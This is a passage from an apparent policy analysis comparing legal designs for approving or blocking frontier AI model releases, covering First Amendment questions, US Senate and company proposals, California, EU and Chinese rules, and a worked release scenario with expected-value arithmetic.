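These protections apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. American courts first faced a similar question about encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with him because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the government settled. In 2000 a second appeals court treated source code in general as protected speech. In 2001 a third agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing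 it because of what the program did.

A fourth appeals court took a narrower view in February 2026, in a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She compared calling all code speech to calling a bank robbery speech because it teaches people how to rob banks. Under the ruling, judges must consider who is communicating with whom and what the code is for.

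The question may now go to the Supreme Court. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Court asked for a response in September, and a motion in October sought to extend the deadline to 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 26-184*, 2026).

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning in weights, and that their main purpose is to tell a computer what to do. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train models. Rozenshtein acknowledges that a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using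 a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He expects this to matter little in practice, since most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

By the same reasoning, the speech objection is stronger when the government limits a hosted service, because the limit restricts what the public can read. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that people who may receive foreign propaganda must also be free to receive a chatbot's answers. He adds that a developer's choices about training data and safeguards are editorial decisions, like those of a newspaper.

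Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California bill in 2024, takes the opposite view. It argues that a model's output is usually not a message from one person to another, because the model can produce statements that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or agrees with. The essay treats models as tools for expression, which receive weaker protection than speech itself. A safety rule would be lawful if it served an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than that aim required. Officials would fail this test if they rejected every application unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

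Courts have resolved very little of this. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida doubted that a chatbot's words were speech and allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but the parties settled.

A court that did apply the First Amendment would probably ask whether a narrower rule could have worked. A hosted model can refuse to write exploits and still answer questions about history or tax, so officials would find it hard to defend blocking the whole service if a filter could block the exploits. Nobody can keep a filter on published weights, so a complete ban on publishing them may be the narrowest rule that works. Exploits are also a poor test case for free speech, because an exploit can break into a computer without anyone reading it.

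Barthold's fear that politicians would dictate what AI can say has more basis. In 2025 Trump issued the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Tillipman reports that the Energy Department then made compliance with the resulting "Unbiased AI Principles" a condition of its contracts and payments. An approval agency with a vague mandate could demand something similar of every model sold to the public. Courts would probably treat such a demand far more severely than a test for exploits, because it would be about opinions.

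### Safeguards that a statute could add

Procedural safeguards protect a company only if officials have to follow the procedure. If an approval law left the government free to use export controls or a supply-chain designation instead, an official who wanted to punish a developer could avoid the hearings and deadlines. Congress would have to make the approval process the only way to block a release, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

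Published criteria are the best protection against the misuse of a vague mandate. If the statute lists the dangers that can justify a refusal, officials cannot openly refuse a model for its politics. A start-up could also find out whether it needed approval, and what it would have to show, before spending its money. But criteria do not make the tests cheaper, and large companies would still have the most influence over how officials wrote the criteria. Detailed procedures can even make it harder for new companies to enter the market, because a company needs lawyers to use them.

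Deadlines make it harder for officials to punish a company by stalling, and they stop a period of early access from lasting indefinitely. But if a model could be released automatically once the deadline passed, officials might declare the application incomplete and restart the clock. Frances Kelsey did this for good reasons with thalidomide, but a hostile official could do it to punish a company. Deadlines can also push officials into approving products too soon, as Carpenter and his colleagues found with drugs.

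Written reasons helped Lin a great deal. The memo on Anthropic relied on the claim that the company had backdoor access to its models after the military installed them. Because the claim was in writing, Anthropic could show that it was false, and the government backed away from it. A duty to give reasons does less to prevent capture, since a company that wins approval has no reason to challenge it. To guard against capture, the agency would also have to publish its reasons for approvals, so that outsiders could see when it had accepted weak evidence from a favoured developer.

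Congress's standard way to protect regulators from political pressure was to create independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer provide it for commissions that wield executive power. Refusing a company permission to release a model would almost certainly be an exercise of executive power. The Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would not have.

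Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a bare majority. If three of a commission's five members belonged to the president's party, requiring four votes to refuse a release would mean that at least one member from the other party had to agree. But the president could dismiss the other party's members. Requiring a minimum number of members is also risky when companies can't release a model without approval, because a commission with too many empty seats could not approve anything. Drug approval has managed without independent commissioners, as the president can dismiss the head of the FDA at any time, but this left the agency exposed to political pressure in the Plan B case.

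Court review is the strongest remaining protection against retaliation, but its speed varies. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. Two weeks later, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) notes that Lin's ruling left that designation standing, and Fortune (2026) reported that the narrower case was still pending in late August. Lin's final decision came six months after the ban. A six-month wait for permission to release a model could use up about half of the model's commercial life.

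Courts are less useful against capture and concentration, because they can act only when someone sues. A member of the public who thinks an agency approved a dangerous model would often struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require. People denied access to a model may also have trouble establishing standing. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring a free-speech case.

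A developer with standing to sue may still prefer not to. Carpenter and Ezell think companies behave better when they need the regulator's goodwill for their next product, but the same need could discourage them from challenging an unfair decision. Anthropic went to court in the spring, after the government had already banned its products from federal agencies. In June, it negotiated over the export directive, and another company sued.

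## How an approval law could be designed

A law on AI releases has to specify what triggers a review, who tests the model, who decides, how long the decision can take, what happens if the deadline passes without one, and where a developer can appeal. It also has to state whether it covers a developer's internal use of a model and the release of open weights. Existing laws and recent proposals differ so much on these points that the same model could reach the public months earlier under one than under another.

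### Full approval

Salvador's *Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. A model would go through five stages:

1. While planning the model, the developer estimates how much computing power the training will take. Above a set threshold, the model needs certification.
2. Before training, the developer needs a Training Authorization, which depends on its plans for the model and on its safety and security measures.
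3. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, called the Certification Basis. The developer plans an experiment to meet each requirement.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for legal release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

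A cyber-capable model's safeguards might, for example, have to withstand a skilled team of testers for 200 hours. The developer would know this requirement well before launch, whereas in June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had no written standard to work towards. The deployment card could also allow restricted access first, much as a REMS lets only certain doctors prescribe a drug.

The design depends heavily on that list of requirements. Salvador counts writing a complete list, and finding a reliable experiment for each requirement, among the five main obstacles to the scheme. Aviation regulators developed their requirements over decades of investigating crashes, but AI regulators have only a few incidents to learn from. Salvador also recommends testing partly trained versions of a model to see how predictably it progresses. If capabilities jump late in training, the regulator may have to rewrite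 the list just before the developer hoped to launch.

Salvador supports the comparison by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which *Certified Safe* puts at two deaths from 2010 to 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane after letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking. An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on developers' staff in the same way, because they know the product best.

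### A power to block in defined cases

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government a narrower power. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In the draft that Stan describes, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

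On these terms, a developer could release its model without permission unless officials objected, and officials could do little if they learned about the model too late. The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests, though Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. Sources told Punchbowl News that Anthropic was part of the difficulty, according to a summary by the news service Newsquawk. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The objection is understandable, since the same department had forced two of Anthropic's models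 offline in June.

The White House was another obstacle. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune thought guardrails for frontier models "make sense", but that President Trump saw no role for Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January. They could pass a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but Trump could still veto it.

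Anthropic objected to the form of the power in the Senate draft, since its chief executive, Amodei, had called in June for a power to block releases. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

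Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk reports and publish a review of them. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop developers from choosing the most lenient.

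The framework offers legislators several ways to enforce these duties. In one of them, the agency could not act on its own opinion of a model. It would have to establish one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

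The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. These restrictions on the agency would probably have prevented the June directive, which officials issued because of a report from Amazon's researchers. They would also leave the agency unable to act if a qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a dangerous model was safe.

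Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue before imposing any remedy, whereas under the Senate draft the developer has to go to court. During a six-week case, the model would stay off the market under the Senate draft but remain on sale under Anthropic's option. For imminent dangers, Anthropic would allow temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them.

Anthropic's framework is less like aircraft certification than Amodei's essay suggests. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which could be almost six months old, and no provision makes the developer wait for that review before launching a new model.

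In November Amodei proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. He suggested that a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that the government should be able to block risky training. These rules would cover developers' internal use of their models, which a check before release misses.

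Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and would find such rules easier to follow than some competitors. But the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework exempt small developers, and a limit on using the strongest models for research would hold back the leading company most. Developers seem more likely to capture the regulator through the tests, because government evaluators would need developers' help to design them.

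### Evaluation without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to launch. It would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could launch without penalty.

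Khan objects that automatic release "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because a model is released when the regulator is too busy to finish evaluating it. She estimates from a House bill that CAISI might receive about $100 million a year, and thinks its main difficulty would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more. She would match funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic release with a limited extension. Khan also accepts that the blueprint avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. That is a considerable advantage after the retaliation against Anthropic in the spring.

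### Limits tied to capability

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Without a law behind it, such an agreement between companies could run into the antitrust problems that already complicate their safety talks.

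The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

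Perplexity falls as models improve, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity without stronger safeguards. Perplexity is easy to calculate and falls fairly steadily, so a regulator could see developers approaching the limit.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Such training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

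Kaplan's criticism seems right for a decision about cyber-offence. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, which probably had little effect on the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score. Perplexity might still help a regulator decide which models to test.

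### Private verifiers with public backing

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards and inspect developers. A developer that joined and passed would receive a certificate that protected it from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose the certificate if it stopped meeting the standards. The government would oversee the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly.

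Private bodies could hire experts at market salaries and revise their standards faster than Congress can amend a law. Amodei would also let authorised private organisations do the testing, and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers. Only Ball's version offers protection from lawsuits as the reward.

How much a developer will do to earn protection from lawsuits depends on how much it expects to lose without it. Suppose it expects a 1% chance each year of misuse that would cost it $20 billion if victims could always prove their case. Protection is then worth $200 million a year, and the developer has reason to spend up to that much on meeting the standards. But victims of hacking can seldom show which model wrote an exploit. If they could do so only one time in ten, protection would be worth $20 million a year. The incentive is therefore weakest for hacking, the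 harm that made Mythos Preview a public issue.

Certification could also reduce caution, because a developer that has passed no longer pays for harm that the standards failed to anticipate. Since verifiers would compete for customers, a lenient one might attract the most business. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), Ball was at the Foundation for American Innovation when he advised on a report about California's law, and had moved to OpenAI by the time it came out. He made his proposal before that move, but OpenAI would benefit from the protection it offers.

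### Disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

California's SB 53 gives officials no say over releases. Since January, it has required the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must also send regular summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

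Ziosi describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The approach has already produced some information that voluntary policies did not. The compliance framework that Anthropic publishes under the law describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk of cyber-offence, which its Responsible Scaling Policy did not cover in April.

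New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York's legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that across the states, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly reflected what developers already did.

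The Senate draft would override these state laws, and a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House proposal is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would replace them. Anthropic would allow federal law to displace state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework.

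The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they should assess risks including cyber-offence and provide a report on each model by the time it goes on the market.

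A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, these powers are close to what Amodei asked Congress for in June. The Commission has had them for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

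### China's filing rules

China already requires official clearance before some AI products launch. Under 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a government can run such a system for hundreds of services.

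The checks are mainly about content. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, lists 31 risks, including undermining state power, promoting ethnic hatred, infringing copyright and giving inaccurate answers. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Under the standard, companies should also watch for people using their models to write malware, but it includes no test of hacking ability.

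These rules show that officials can quickly introduce fixed, measurable tests, though this is much easier when testing for forbidden answers than for the risk of rare catastrophes. They also confirm the fear that governments will use approval to control opinions. They do little about cyber-offence because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company doesn't need this clearance to build a model for its own use or to publish a model's weights for people abroad to download.

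### The designs side by side

The tables use OpenAI's June blueprint, because its November proposal leaves most of these points open.

| Design | What triggers it | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above a computing threshold | Developer, with the regulator checking | Regulator |
| Senate draft | Among the most advanced models | Not settled | Government |
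| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or spending | Developer and an independent evaluator | Agency or court, in listed cases |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Among the most capable models | CAISI | Only the developer |
| Ball's verifiers | Developer chooses to join | Licensed private body | Only the developer |
| California | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Only the developer |
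| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer, and the Commission if it wishes | Commission |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Developer, with regulators checking | Cyberspace regulator |

| Design | If officials are late or silent | Appeal | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Model waits | Ordinary court review of agencies | Covered from before training | Covered before release |
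| Senate draft | Model goes out | Federal court | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's framework | Model goes out | Fast-track court review | Riskier internal models appear in reports | Same rules as other models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Model goes out after a statutory deadline | No veto to appeal | Periodic outside assessments | Evaluated before release |
| Ball's verifiers | Model goes out without protection from lawsuits | Another verifier | Depends on the verifier's standards | Depends on the verifier's standards |
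| California | Model goes out | Courts decide on fines | Risk summaries go to the state | Same rules as other models |
| EU AI Act | Model goes out | EU courts | Mostly outside the Act | Covered if the model poses systemic risk |
| China | Service waits | No special procedure | Not covered | Covered only when used in a public service |

Only *Certified Safe* and China's rules make a developer wait to release its model if officials do nothing. The June executive order would not, because its process is voluntary.

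### One model under four designs

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and reports that it is very good at hacking. The developer wants to give the model to 50 security organisations on 1 April and sell it to the public through an API, with safeguards, on 1 May. Outside testers need three months, until 1 June. They find that the model is far better at hacking than anything on the market and that a skilled attacker can get past its safeguards in a day. The developer then needs two months to fix the safeguards and have them tested again.

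| Design | Security organisations get it | The public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | 1 June | 1 August |
| Anthropic's framework | 1 April | 1 May to 15 June, then again from 1 August |
| OpenAI's blueprint | 1 April | 1 May |
| California | 1 April | 1 May |

Under *Certified Safe*, nobody outside the company may use the model until the experiments end. The regulator could then issue a card for restricted access on 1 June and another for general release once the safeguards pass. Defenders would get access two months later than under the other designs, unless the regulator agreed during training to approve restricted access sooner.

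Anthropic's framework lets the developer launch on schedule. The evaluator's finding on 1 June gives the agency grounds to act, and under the table's assumptions a court orders the developer to withdraw general access two weeks later. By then, the public, including any criminals, would have had the model with weak safeguards for about six weeks. Even with faster testers, the agency might struggle to act sooner, because the relevant violation concerns the risk from models "as deployed".

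Suppose a statute based on OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI 60 days from 1 March to test a model. If CAISI is still testing on 30 April, the developer may launch the next day. If CAISI finishes in time and the result is bad, the developer must publish it but may still launch on 1 May. In that case, the developer might well hold back to protect its reputation, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

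California's law requires a transparency report by 1 April, the day the security organisations get access. The state could fine the developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it could not stop the launch. The law does not require the outside test that found the weak safeguards, so the state might never learn that they were weak.

Faster testing would remove much of the delay caused by full approval. If the testers needed one month instead of three, the security organisations could have the model on 1 April even under *Certified Safe*, and the public could have it on 1 June. A government that wanted full approval without long delays would therefore need to pay for enough testers before the law took effect.

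### When the regulator is late

If the developer instead published the weights on 1 May, the court order of 15 June would be almost useless because people would already have copies.

The best rule for a missed deadline therefore depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Suppose a regulator needs one more month and there is a 20% chance that the model is too dangerous to release. A safe model brings a benefit of 1 each month and a dangerous one does a net harm of 3. Letting a hosted model launch during that month brings an average gain of

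0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

If the model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator orders the developer to switch it off. Published weights would go on doing harm until attackers could get something comparable elsewhere. If that took five months, the result would be

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 × 5 = −2.2.

With these numbers, a law should let the hosted model launch at the deadline and make the open-weight model wait. The case for launching the hosted model is narrow, however, because the first result would be −0.2 if the chance of danger were 30%.

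OpenAI's deadline rule treats hosted models and open weights the same. Khan's limited extension would help with both, since a regulator that was nearly finished could complete its work and the developer would still know the latest date for an answer. For open weights, a law might also need to require the regulator to decide by the end of the extension. Otherwise, if the regulator still lacked the staff to finish, the model would be released by default and nobody could take it back.
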